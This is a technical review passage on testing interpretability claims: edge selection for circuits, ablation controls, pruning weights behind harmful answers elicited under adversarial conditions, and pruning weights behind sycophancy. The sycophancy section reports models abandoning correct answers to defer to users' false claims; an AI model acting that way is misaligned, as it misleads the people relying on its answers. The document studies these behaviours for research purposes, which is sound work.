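A 2025 competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark tested whether better edge selection leads to better circuits. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the EAP-IG scoring method but changed how they chose edges from the scores. They had noticed that some edges' scores change sign when the data is resampled. Across ten resamples, this happened to 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task and 6.5% in a small Qwen model on multiple-choice questions.

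Their first change was to bootstrap the scores and keep only edges whose sign was consistent. They computed each edge's mean score μ and standard deviation σ over τ = 10 resamples (τ here is a count, not a loss budget) and required the interval

μ ± 1.96 × σ / √τ

to lie entirely on one side of a threshold. This interval is too narrow for the purpose. The standard deviation across bootstrap resamples already estimates the uncertainty of the score, and dividing it by √10 shrinks the interval to about a third of its proper width. An edge with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10 gets an interval from 0.04 to 0.16 and passes a threshold of zero, when the usual interval would run from −0.10 to 0.30. More resamples would narrow the interval further without adding any data.

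The second change reserved a share of the places for edges with positive scores. With 100 places and a ratio of 0.6, the 60 edges with the highest positive scores go in first, and the remaining edges with the largest absolute scores fill the other 40 places. The third change replaced the usual greedy construction with an integer program, a method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices. The greedy construction works backwards from the output and adds the best edge at each step. The integer program searched for the set of edges with the highest total score that fitted the size limit and left no dead ends.

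Nikankin and colleagues chose the best combination for each measure on validation data, then compared it with the greedy method on the public test sets for six pairs of model and task. The chosen combinations improved CPR in four of the six pairs, with the largest gain from 2.27 to 2.51. They also improved CMD in four, but by no more than 0.003, and one of the two losses was about 0.010. For Gemma 2 on multiple-choice questions, the combination improved CMD from 0.123 to 0.105 on the validation data but worsened it from 0.088 to 0.091 on the test data. Each of those two sets has only 50 questions, so this reversal is not surprising.

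*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives the private test results for nine pairs. Compared with standard EAP-IG, the entry had a better CPR in seven. Its CMD was better in three, equal in three and worse in three, including one where it was much worse (0.45 against 0.14, for Llama 3.1 on multiple-choice questions). A rival entry that averaged the scores of several methods had a better CPR for GPT-2 Small (2.43 against 1.89).

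The bootstrap filter shows why the measure has to match the claim. On the validation data for the indirect-object task, it raised the Qwen model's CPR from 2.26 to 2.62 but worsened its CMD from 0.025 to 0.285. The filtered circuits favoured the right answer more strongly but were much less like the model they came from.

In early experiments, the integer program found sets of edges with much higher total scores than the greedy method did, but the resulting circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that the scores do not approximate the edges' true importance closely enough. Another likely reason is that scoring edges separately leaves out their joint effects.

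## Removing the selected parts and comparing with controls

The removal test is easy to run but harder to interpret, because a network can lose a behaviour for reasons that have little to do with that behaviour.

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports an extreme case in which masking three of the more than 1.1 billion neurons in a language model with 72 billion weights made the whole model collapse. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by up to 20 orders of magnitude. The search found the same neurons whatever text the researchers used, so probably everything the model does depends on them. Someone studying French grammar in that model could rank those three neurons at the top and find that removing them destroys the model's grammar, but its arithmetic would be destroyed too.

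### What each control rules out

The remedy is to compare the removal with other removals, and the target behaviour with other behaviours.

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Matched random parts | Any removal of this size in these places would do the same harm |
| Next-ranked parts | Any parts with fairly high scores would do the same harm |
| Reversed ranking | The order of the scores has nothing to do with the behaviour |
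| Tests of general ability | The removal damages the whole network |

Selected parts that pass one of these comparisons still need to be tested with the others. In the three-unit example, removing C lowers the evidence for T by 0.5, while removing A or B alone does not change it, so C has a larger effect than every control of its own size. Only a test on U, where removing C lowers the evidence from 3 to 0, shows that C mostly serves another behaviour.

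Weights drawn at random from a whole network come mostly from its largest matrices, and most of them are small. For those reasons alone, removing them might do less harm than removing the selected weights, so random controls need to be matched to the selection. Sheng and Fu therefore took the same number of non-zero weights from each matrix for their random controls. The top-ranked weights beat these controls in 16 of 18 cases.

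*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* builds the control into its measure of necessity:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

The control set has the same number of attention heads and the same number of feed-forward blocks as the circuit, all from outside the circuit. If the intact model gets 90% of answers right, and this falls to 80% without the control set and 35% without the circuit, necessity is (80 − 35)/90, or 0.5. For circuits made of heads and blocks, necessity was clearly positive on five of six tasks and low on the sixth, Boolean logic.

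Sometimes a circuit leaves too few parts of the same type for a matched control. In two Gemma 2 models, over 93% of the parts in the circuits found by EAP-IG were feed-forward blocks. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 such blocks among its 234 parts, so a circuit with a tenth of the parts would use about 21 of them and leave five for a control.

Removing general-purpose blocks will hurt every task more than removing random ones, so even a well-matched random control can't show that a circuit is specific to its task. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit of heads and blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. For circuits of single neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. Both kinds of circuit had passed the necessity test on most tasks.

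Removing the next-ranked parts is a stricter control, since they also have high scores. If removing them harms the behaviour as much as removing the selected parts does, the behaviour depends on more of the network than the researcher selected, and the cutoff has no special meaning. Another control is to remove the lowest-ranked parts. With signed scores, this should strengthen the behaviour. In the version of the three-unit model with a fourth unit, D, that subtracts 1 from the evidence for T, removing D raises that evidence from 1.5 to 2.5. With absolute scores, removing the lowest-ranked parts should change very little.

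### Behaviour-Targeted Attribution and Pruning

Orgad and colleagues combine several of these comparisons in their study of harmful answers. Their five-step method, Behaviour-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP), protects other abilities while selecting the weights to remove. Shapira and colleagues use a version of this method.

1. Collect a scoring set and a preservation set. The scoring set had 412 harmful requests, with answers from a version of the model that would comply. The preservation set had 412 ordinary instructions and answers, without any related to safety.

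2. Score every weight on the target examples with the signed first-order estimate. The loss is −log p(answer | request), which is large when the model finds the answer unlikely.

3. Score every weight on the preservation set with the absolute value of the same estimate.

4. Set to zero the top fraction q of weights by target score, except those in the top fraction p by preservation score.

5. Choose p and q on separate validation data. The team looked for the settings with the best accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, among those that brought harmfulness below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If no setting did so, they took the one with the lowest harmfulness that cost no more than a tenth of the trivia accuracy.

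Because of the last step, good trivia accuracy after pruning is partly a result of selection. The other benchmarks are a fairer test of how much pruning reduces performance.

Scoring also worked much better when the examples left out the special markers that chat models normally receive around each turn of a conversation. Orgad and colleagues suspect that the markers draw the scores towards weights that process the format. Any behaviour study can run into this problem, because the scoring examples usually share features unrelated to the behaviour.

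The three-unit example shows how B-TAP can miss a separable mechanism. Let T be the target and U the behaviour to preserve. The first-order scores for T are 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for C. C is also the only unit with a preservation score above zero, so the method protects it, and the scores give no basis for selecting A or B. Yet removing A and B together would cut the evidence for T from 2.5 to 0.5 and leave U unchanged. A failure to separate two behaviours is therefore weaker evidence than a success.

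### Harmful answers before and after pruning

Orgad and colleagues applied B-TAP to three language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They removed roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 of the Llama model's 8 billion.

All three models have had safety training and mostly refuse harmful requests, so the team used adversarial conditions to elicit harmful answers. An automatic classifier scored each answer from 0 (a refusal or a harmless answer) to 1 (full compliance with specific and relevant content). The table gives the largest reduction the team found on validation requests while keeping the drop in trivia accuracy to at most five percentage points.

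| Model | Score before pruning | Reduction | Score before pruning, refusal prevented | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.58 | 92.2% | 0.79 | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.17 | 96.3% | 0.64 | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.21 | 94.0% | 0.66 | 90.8% |

The columns with refusal prevented are more informative, because a pruned model could otherwise score low by refusing more often, and pruning did increase refusals. Scores also fell when the models could not refuse, so the removal must have damaged their ability to produce the answers as well.

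These results come from the best of many settings, so they probably overstate the effect a little. The reductions ranged from 32% to more than 99% on requests from other datasets in five further adversarial conditions. The only exception was at one strength of one condition, where the pruned Llama model scored higher than the intact one (0.245 versus 0.218).

Pruning left most general abilities intact. The benchmarks covered reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions, with the largest drop in the last. The pruned models became more cautious, most clearly on legitimate questions close to topics that models learn to refuse. When asked for harmless financial advice, the intact Llama model refused 2.3% of the time and the pruned one 70.1%. The pruned Qwen models still answered nearly all of these questions, but the 14-billion-weight model apologised first in 73%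 of cases and the larger one in 46%. Standard benchmarks would have missed most of this damage, so tests of general ability should include harmless requests that closely resemble the target behaviour.

When the pruned models could not refuse, they often responded to harmful requests with repetitive or incoherent text. This still counts as a loss of the harmful behaviour, but it looks more like a breakdown on certain subjects than the clean removal of one skill. The models could still largely recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, and further training largely restored the harmful answers. Pruning had therefore disrupted the models' ability to produce these answers without erasing the knowledge behind them.

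Orgad and colleagues found that pruning the weights selected for any one category of harm, such as malware or hate speech, also substantially reduced harmful answers in almost all the other categories. They excluded requests that belonged to both the category used for scoring and the one used for testing, so a request for malware that steals personal data could not appear in a test of transfer from malware to privacy violations. The selected weights also overlapped substantially between categories, but hardly at all with the weights selected for trivia questions.

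The team reads the transfer as evidence of components shared across harm types. The results on financial advice suggest a slightly different description, which the team also considers: the shared weights may be tied to subjects the model has learned to refuse, whether or not a particular answer would be harmful. Both descriptions predict transfer from malware to hate speech, but only the second predicts trouble with harmless questions about investments.

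### The controls for the harm study

The random control in this study is unusually strict. For every weight matrix, Orgad and colleagues counted the pruned weights and sorted them by size into 20 bins. They drew the same number of other weights from each bin, using neighbouring bins if one ran out. The control set therefore had the same number of weights in every matrix and almost the same distribution of sizes, but shared no weights with the original set.

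Across three random draws, removing the control set left harmfulness and general ability close to the intact model's levels in every condition tested. So the number of weights removed, their sizes and the matrices they came from can't explain the original effect.

But this control is weak, because removing the random weights has no effect. The team points out that the great majority of single weights in models of this size are unimportant, so almost any informative score would pick a more damaging set. They also chose not to match the rows of the matrices, which correspond to particular units, because the score may partly detect which units matter. The control therefore can't show whether these exact weights matter or whether removing other weights attached to the same units would do as much damage. Drawing random weights from the same rows would test this.

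In a more demanding comparison, Orgad and colleagues left the original set in place and pruned the next-ranked fraction q of weights instead. This also reduced harmful answers, but consistently by less. The difference was modest in Llama and pronounced in both Qwen models, and it grew under stronger adversarial conditions. In Llama, pruning the next-ranked weights also damaged instruction following more than pruning the original set did. In the Qwen models it did less damage, but it also reduced harmful answers much less.

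Of the two groups of weights tested, the top-ranked group matters more to the behaviour, but importance does not drop sharply at the cutoff. The next group also supports the behaviour, so the pruned set is not a complete list of the weights involved.

As another control, Orgad and colleagues tested whether B-TAP can make any ability look separable. They sampled 1,000 trivia questions, scored the weights that supported each model's answers, and ran the same procedure over a range of settings. In all three models, factual accuracy and the ability to produce harmful answers fell roughly in proportion. They conclude that clean separation is a property of the behaviour, not an automatic result of the method. They don't claim that harmful answers are the only behaviour that separates.

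The result rules out an automatic separation, but it doesn't clearly show that factual knowledge has no separable parts. The classifier gives higher scores to specific and relevant detail, so a model that has lost its facts should score lower on harmful answers for that reason alone. Trivia questions also cover many unrelated facts, and a narrower target, such as capital cities, might behave differently. Duplicated parts could also hide a separable mechanism, as A and B do in the three-unit example.

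The team also tested models without safety training. In the Llama model, the largest reduction within the same five-point limit was 47.5% before instruction and safety training and 92.2% afterwards. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, the largest reduction was only 12.2% when the team prevented refusals. These differences suggest that safety training makes the weights behind harmful answers easier to separate. The team acknowledges that it would need a controlled training experiment to distinguish the effect of safety training from that of additional training in general.

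Orgad and colleagues claim only that the pruned weights are necessary for the behaviour, not that they are sufficient. Their method cannot support a claim of sufficiency, because the preservation step is likely to exclude any weight that the behaviour shares with ordinary tasks, even if the behaviour depends on it heavily.

### Random and reversed rankings

*Circuit Condensation* tests rankings by measuring how many edges a method can remove while keeping the behaviour. It cuts the lowest-ranked edges first. Between cuts, it retrains only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that the reduced network reproduces the original model's outputs. It accepts a cut only if task accuracy stays within five percentage points of the full network's and perplexity on a mixed set of other text rises by no more than 5%.

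The study covered four behaviours in eight models. When the edges were ordered randomly, the final circuits were at least 2.6 times larger than with the EAP-IG ranking, with a median of 50 times larger. When the method tried to cut the highest-ranked edges first, it could not make any acceptable cuts. Both results would be very unlikely if the ranking contained no information about the behaviour.

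Because this method retrains the model as it prunes, these figures partly measure how well a ranking guides the retraining. The study also searched for circuits in the original models without changing any weights, which is closer to the usual case. At comparable accuracy, circuits from a random ranking were on average 103 times the size of the condensed ones, while circuits from EAP-IG were 8.1 times their size. The random circuits were therefore about 13 times the size of the EAP-IG circuits.

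The study then removed each condensed circuit and compared the result with removing an equal number of random edges. These are the median accuracies.

| Behaviour | Intact | Circuit removed | Random edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object task | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Completing the description of a function | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

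The accuracy of 0.52 is close to the 0.50 expected from guessing between the two names. In the agreement row, removing random edges accounts for 12 of the 52 points of lost accuracy, so the control matters even when the effect is large. This control matches only the number of edges, so it doesn't rule out an effect of their location.

A further test matched location by replacing every head in the circuit that fed directly into the output with another head from the same layer. Median accuracy fell by 0.62, and 30 of the 32 circuits did no better than chance. This is strong evidence that the choice of heads matters in the condensed model, but weaker evidence about the original. The adapter was trained with the chosen heads connected, and its training did not require the other heads to stay useful. However, a circuit found in the original model by the usual ranking contained a median of 100%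 of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% for a random set of the same size.

### Random tickets

Several earlier studies had found that rankings that looked careful could be uninformative. Two, both from 2020, examined pruning before training. Researchers had hoped to find, in an untrained network, small subnetworks or "tickets" that could learn as well as the whole network. SNIP, the source of B-TAP's scoring rule, was one method for finding them.

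Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, corrupted the data used to choose the tickets by giving images random labels and shuffling their pixels. After training on the real images, a subnetwork chosen from the corrupted data did as well as one chosen from the real data. They also randomly rearranged the surviving connections within each layer of existing tickets, and the final accuracy again did not drop, so only the number of weights kept in each layer seemed to matter.

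They then ignored the scores, used simple rules to set the fraction of weights to keep in each layer, and chose those weights at random. With 90% of an image classifier's weights removed, these "random tickets" reached 93.77% accuracy on a standard test, compared with 93.65% for SNIP and 93.70% for the full network.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, found the same for SNIP and three other rules. Shuffling the choice of weights within layers did no harm when they pruned before training, but it reduced accuracy when they pruned a trained network by weight size. When they applied SNIP after training had begun, it became more accurate and more sensitive to shuffling. SNIP's formula therefore had some use, but there was little for it to detect in an untrained network.

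B-TAP applies the same product of weight and gradient to fully trained models. Its random control is stricter than the shuffle because it preserves the sizes of the weights as well as their number in each matrix, and B-TAP's rankings clearly pass this test. B-TAP also does not retrain the model after removing weights, whereas a random ticket goes through a full training run that can adapt its remaining connections to the task.

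Later work has also found tickets that pass these controls. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) compared its subnetworks with shuffled versions and with versions that kept the least promising weights. The original subnetworks consistently did better, especially when few weights remained. The proportion of weights kept in each layer was similar to that in other methods, so the advantage seems to come from the choice of individual weights.

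The corrupted-data check would also be useful in studies of behaviour. A researcher could pair the scoring prompts with wrong answers and recompute the scores. If removing the new top-ranked weights damaged the behaviour as much as removing the original ones, the original scores must have depended on something other than the correct answers, such as the format or subject of the prompts.

### Memorised text with a known location

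Comparisons with random parts can show that a ranking is better than chance, but measuring how much of the right set it finds requires knowing that set. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created a known set for their injection benchmark. They trained a new piece of information into a small subset of a model's weights and checked whether each method could identify those weights. Their deletion benchmark used text that a model had memorised during its original training. They switched off the neurons each method selected and measured how much of the memorised passage the model lost.

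The two benchmarks make up for each other's weaknesses. Injection provides a known answer, but ordinary training may not confine information to such a small part of the network. Deletion uses naturally memorised text, but nobody knows which neurons store it, so it needs the same controls as any other removal test.

*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) summarises the outcome as favourable to methods derived from pruning, but with the reservation that removing the selected neurons, which did contribute to the memorised passage, often affected the memory of other passages too. Neurons can be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it. This familiar problem appears here on a finer scale than in most studies, because the other behaviour is just recalling a different piece of text. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) later reused two of the methods, a learned mask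 and integrated gradients. It removed the same proportion of neurons from every layer, so its results can't depend on one method removing more from an especially sensitive layer.

### Localisation and editing

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact helps to rewrite it. The experiments used GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, and 652 facts that it completed correctly, such as which city a landmark is in.

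To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, which is a copying test. They added noise to the model's representation of the subject, so that it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the clean activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how far the right answer recovered:

tracing effect = p(right answer, noisy subject, layers restored) − p(right answer, noisy subject)

They then used an editing method called ROME to change the weights of one layer so that the model would give a chosen false answer. If facts are easiest to rewrite where they are stored, edits should work best at layers with large tracing effects.

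Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At the layer that ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. The team also tried other versions of the editing problem, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing was related to success in a version built to resemble tracing, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better.

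This shows that a successful edit is poor evidence for a location. Many earlier studies had supported their claims by changing the selected component and observing the expected change in behaviour. Hase and colleagues point out that this test does not rule out that changing a different component would have worked as well or better. Causal tracing may still have given the right locations, because a later layer can overwrite a fact that an earlier one supplied, just as a new unit could push the evidence for T down without touching A, B or C.

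*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) partly addresses this question for single neurons. When the researchers kept their editing procedure the same but replaced the selected neurons with random ones, edits succeeded less often and carried over less well to related questions, so selection helped. Hase and colleagues, however, had compared locations that all allowed good edits, with success rates above 96% at every tested layer except the last. A ranking can easily beat random selection without being much help in choosing the best of several workable locations.

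## Testing held-out behaviours

In the three-unit example, C ranks first for T by exact removal, yet removing it eliminates only 20% of T's evidence and all of U's. A researcher can discover the effect on U only by measuring a behaviour that wasn't used to choose C.

### What "held-out" can mean

Researchers use the word "held-out" for three different tests.

| What is new in the test | Result that supports the claim | What it rules out |
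|---|---|---|
| The examples | The target behaviour still suffers | The scores only fitted the scoring set |
| The form of the behaviour | The target behaviour still suffers | The parts handle one wording, format or subject |
| The behaviour itself | The other behaviour survives | The parts serve this other behaviour equally |

Testing on new examples matters because a network has far more weights than a scoring set has examples. If a researcher uses a few hundred prompts to pick 1,000 weights out of billions, some will score well by luck. New forms of the behaviour are a harder test. Orgad and colleagues, for example, tested transfer from one type of harmful request to another. Passing both tests supports a broader claim of necessity, but it doesn't show that the weights are specific to the behaviour. C would pass both because it adds 0.5 to the evidence for T whenever it is active.

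To test specificity, the other behaviour has to be absent from the scoring set, the preservation set and the data used to tune the settings. A method that protects the weights behind arithmetic will tend to leave arithmetic intact. That helps if the aim is to keep arithmetic, but it doesn't show that arithmetic and the target behaviour depended on separate weights to begin with.

Many studies test specificity by running a few general benchmarks after the removal. These can rule out a general collapse, but removing a thousand random weights from a large model usually leaves benchmark scores intact too, so almost any small set should pass. Benchmarks also tend to cover abilities remote from the target, while closely related behaviours are the most likely to share its parts. No study can test every behaviour, so specificity is always relative to the ones tested, and testing two or three closely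 related behaviours is more informative than testing a dozen remote abilities.

### Sycophancy and useful updating

Shapira and colleagues found that sycophancy, which they define as deferring to a user's false claim, is closely related to deferring to credible sources. They first tested models' behaviour by adding suggested answers to factual questions and varying who made the suggestion. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%, so Opus looks much less sycophantic. But Opus also adopted suggestions from credible sources, such as textbooks, less often than Sonnet (27% against 98%), and half of those suggestions were correct. Instructions that made a model defer less to users also made it defer less to credible sources, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 across the frontier models).

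This suggested that sycophancy might be one case of a more general and mostly useful process, in which a model revises its answer when the prompt contains new information. The team tested this by pruning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version of B-TAP. For each model, the scoring set had 512 examples in which the model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly but gave up the right answer because the user either suggested a wrong option or doubted the right one. The preservation set had 256 ordinary instructions and 256 factual questions without any suggestion. Neither set contained a correct suggestion or a claim from anyone but the user.

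The team then set 1,000 weights in each model to zero, or about one weight in ten million. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model abandoned a correct answer under pressure from the user.

| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, same wording | 57.4 | 37.5 | 51.3 | 29.4 |
| New questions, more natural wording | 54.2 | 35.7 | 53.5 | 31.6 |
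| New dataset, same wording | 58.9 | 39.0 | 52.4 | 31.7 |
| New dataset, more natural wording | 56.5 | 38.6 | 54.7 | 33.6 |
| User hopes for a particular answer | 57.7 | 38.7 | 73.6 | 36.0 |
| User objects after the model has answered | 84.7 | 48.6 | 38.1 | 14.8 |
| User gives a reason for the wrong answer | 89.7 | 55.4 | 72.1 | 45.5 |

The reduction carries over to new questions, a new dataset, new phrasings and new kinds of pressure. Removing random weights of similar size from the same matrices changed the rates by at most half a percentage point in every test. But Llama still gave in on more than a third of questions in every test, so the behaviour does not depend on the 1,000 weights alone.

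General abilities changed little. Across twelve tests of reading, knowledge, programming and learning from examples, the largest drop was 3.2 points in Llama and 3.7 in Qwen. Two of the tests were closer to the target behaviour than ordinary benchmarks are. In these, the team replaced category names such as "sports" with arbitrary labels such as "foo", so the model had to learn their meaning from examples in the prompt. Accuracy hardly changed in Llama and rose slightly in Qwen. However, 100 questions per test are too few to detect a small loss, and Qwen had little room to fall because it started at 35% on a four-way choice where guessing gets 25%.

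To check whether these weights were specific to sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues also tested claims from sources described as reliable, including professors, reference works and the output of a tool. They measured how far a claim moved the model in log-odds, defined as log(p / (1 − p)) for an answer with probability p.

| Claim in the prompt | Llama before | Llama after | Change | Qwen before | Qwen after | Change |
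|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | −35% | 16.37 | 9.42 | −42% |
| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | −40% | 24.97 | 15.91 | −36% |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | −53% | 24.86 | 18.72 | −25% |
| Reliable source doubts a wrong answer | 1.84 | 1.57 | −15% | 17.20 | 11.29 | −34% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because in both the model starts with the right answer and is then given a false claim. Pruning reduced the influence of a reliable source about as much as the influence of the user. The third row shows that pruning also makes the model less likely to accept a correction. Suppose Llama gives the right answer a probability of 1% and a textbook then states that answer. The original model's shift of 6.14 raises the probability to about 82%, but the pruned model's shift of 2.86 raises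 it only to about 15%. The pruned model is less sycophantic largely because claims of any kind change its answers less, even when it is wrong and the source is right.

The pruning result can still be true. The weights do support sycophancy, and they may be fairly specific to revising an answer in response to a claim. But "sycophancy weights" would be the wrong name for them. It is too narrow because the weights also serve useful corrections, and too broad because removing them did not consistently reduce flattering feedback on users' work or agreement with users' moral judgments. For example, after removal, the average rate of overly positive feedback went from 49.4% to 49.9% in Llama and from 42.2% to 47.9% in Qwen.

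### Overlap between two selections

Using the same method and preservation data, the team also scored the weights on 512 examples in which a reliable source, and never the user, made the claim. If sycophancy and updating depend on the same weights, the weights selected this way should include many of the original 1,000.

| Comparison with the sycophancy selection | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour, resampled examples | 84.7% | 69.9% |
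| Claims from reliable sources | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| Recalling trivia | 1.0% | 0.7% |

Reruns on the same behaviour share only 70% to 85% of their weights, so that range is a realistic ceiling for any overlap. The overlap of about a third is large against that ceiling, and two random sets of 1,000 weights out of billions would share almost none. The trivia comparison is a weaker control than it looks because its questions had no answer options, so some of the shared weights might handle the multiple-choice format. However, the preservation set contained multiple-choice questions, which should have protected the most important of these weights.

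About two-thirds of the weights on each list do not appear on the other. The team could remove only the unshared sycophancy weights and measure both behaviours again. If sycophancy fell and useful updating did not, the two behaviours would be partly separable. If both fell, the unshared weights on the two lists would probably belong to a common pool, and each selection would have picked up only part of it.

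### Subtracting one circuit from another

A researcher can also try to build specificity into the selection instead of testing for it afterwards. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Skill Path* that circuits found on real text pick up skills other than the intended one, because the examples involve those skills too. If some prompts for a repetition task also involve arithmetic, part of the circuit may be there for the arithmetic. They therefore also find circuits for versions of each text altered to remove the target skill, and keep only the paths that appear for the original text and not for the altered versions.

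Sheng and Fu do something similar with their proof-writing networks, where single-rule proofs are "atomic" tasks and proofs that combine rules are "compositional" ones. They take the circuit for a compositional task and remove every part that also appears in the circuits for two corresponding atomic tasks. They call what remains the bridge nodes:

bridge nodes = parts in the compositional circuit − parts in either atomic circuit

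If the bridge nodes combine rules, removing them should harm the compositional task but not the atomic ones. Sheng and Fu replaced the bridge nodes' activations with averages and tested each task on 200 examples. These are the results for the network with 75% of its weights at zero, after reinforcement learning.

| Compositional task | Bridge nodes removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Atomic tasks after |
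|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or r | 3,726 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| (p or q) and r | 3,080 | 0.995 | 0.940 | 0.995–1.000 |
| (p and q) or (r and s) | 20,415 | 0.990 | 0.460 | 0.995–1.000 |
| (p and q) and r | 6,675 | 0.995 | 0.405 | 1.000 |
| (p or q) or r | 20,509 | 0.975 | 0.295 | 1.000 |

The separation is striking, since in the last row the network still solved every atomic problem after losing about a quarter of the 81,920 candidate parts. But the atomic tasks are not fully held out. Their circuits determined which parts to exclude from the bridge set, so they acted much like a preservation set. Sheng and Fu tested each bridge set on the two atomic tasks whose circuits they had subtracted, but not on other atomic tasks or the other compositional tasks. Those tests would show whether the bridge nodes serve one combination of rules, combinations in general, or something else that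 the two atomic tasks do not need.

The pattern is also less regular in other networks. Sheng and Fu repeated the removal in three more networks, giving 20 network-task pairs. In nine of the 20, compositional accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point. But in two networks without reinforcement learning, removing the bridge nodes for "(p and q) and r" reduced accuracy from 0.995 to zero.

As a further control, they compared some of the bridge nodes with an equal number of non-bridge nodes from the same layers, of the same type and with similar selection scores. In the network shown above, removing the non-bridge nodes reduced compositional accuracy to between 0 and 0.085 and atomic accuracy to between 0 and 0.41. Removing the matched bridge nodes left compositional accuracy between 0.79 and 0.97 and spared the atomic tasks. The bridge nodes were therefore more selective for compositional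 tasks, although the non-bridge nodes were more important to both kinds of task.

Summarising such a comparison in one number can mislead. Sheng and Fu define a set's selectivity as its compositional drop minus its average atomic drop, then subtract the selectivity of the non-bridge set from that of the bridge set. In the dense network after reinforcement learning, the bridge set for "(p and q) or r" scores +46.5 points, although removing all of its bridge nodes left accuracy unchanged at 0.535. If removing the non-bridge set reduces accuracy on both kinds of task to zero, the compositional task loses only 53.5 points while the atomic tasks lose 100, because they started higher. That gives the non-bridge set a selectivity of −46.5, and subtracting it from a bridge selectivity of zero gives +46.5. Sheng and Fu therefore report the raw accuracies alongside the score, and these are worth reading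 first.

### Running one task's circuit on another

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, compared ten related behaviours in a single network. They trained a translation-style transformer with about 58 million weights to perform operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. They learned a mask over the neurons for each operation, then ran each resulting circuit on the other operations. These keep-only tests show which other operations a circuit can perform, but not which would suffer without it.

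| Circuit kept | Accuracy on copy | Accuracy on repeat | Accuracy on reverse | Accuracy on swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 99% | 0% | 10% | 16% |
| Repeat (write the string twice) | 90% | 86% | 12% | 21% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Swap | 65% | 0% | 27% | 94% |

Repeating a string includes copying it, so it makes sense that the repeat circuit can copy a string but the copy circuit can't repeat one. Testing only one circuit on the other's task would have missed this asymmetry.

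The choice of measure matters a lot when behaviours resemble each other. Mondorf and colleagues also scored how closely each circuit's predictions matched the full model's, with 1 meaning identical. On the swap task, the copy circuit scored 0.64 overall but only 0.01 on the positions where the correct outputs for copying and swapping differ. The overall score is weak evidence that the circuit can swap, because swapping changes only the first and last symbols and leaves the middle of the string unchanged. Removal tests can mislead in the same way. Breaking the copying of middle symbols would damage both tasks, and an average over all positions could hide the effect of removing a part that only exchanges the first and last symbols.

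Overlap between circuits poorly predicted whether one could do another's task. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting a string (moving its first symbol to the end) overlapped by 0.36 to 0.42. Each keeps about 16% of the neurons, so random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.09. Yet the reverse circuit scored 1% on swapping and 0% on shifting. This is a reason not to rely on overlap alone. The evidence about sycophancy is stronger because Shapira and colleagues also measured how removal affected updating.

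Two features of the method complicate the results. The circuits differ in size, from 13% of neurons for copying to 39% for putting a second string before the first, and the largest circuit also did best on other tasks of its type. A large circuit may succeed on other tasks because it keeps more of the network. The team also filled in the missing neurons with averages from the circuit's original task when they ran it on a new one. For the copy circuit, those averages may carry the information that the task is copying, which would push the circuit towards copying regardless of which task the input specified.

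### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long faced the same problem with brain damage. If a patient can no longer do T but can still do U, the damage might have hit a part that serves only T, or T might just be harder, so that any damage would affect it first. Sheng and Fu's compositional tasks may likewise just be harder, since they need longer commands and an answer counts as correct only if every token is right. One way to check would be to remove few enough non-bridge nodes to leave atomic accuracy at 0.995 and see whether compositional accuracy still falls.

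In a double dissociation, removing one set of parts harms T much more than U, and removing another set does the reverse. This answers the objection about difficulty, because T would have to be both harder and easier than U for difficulty to explain both results. In the three-unit example, removing A and B together reduces T by 80% and leaves U unchanged, while removing C reduces U by 100% and T by 20%.

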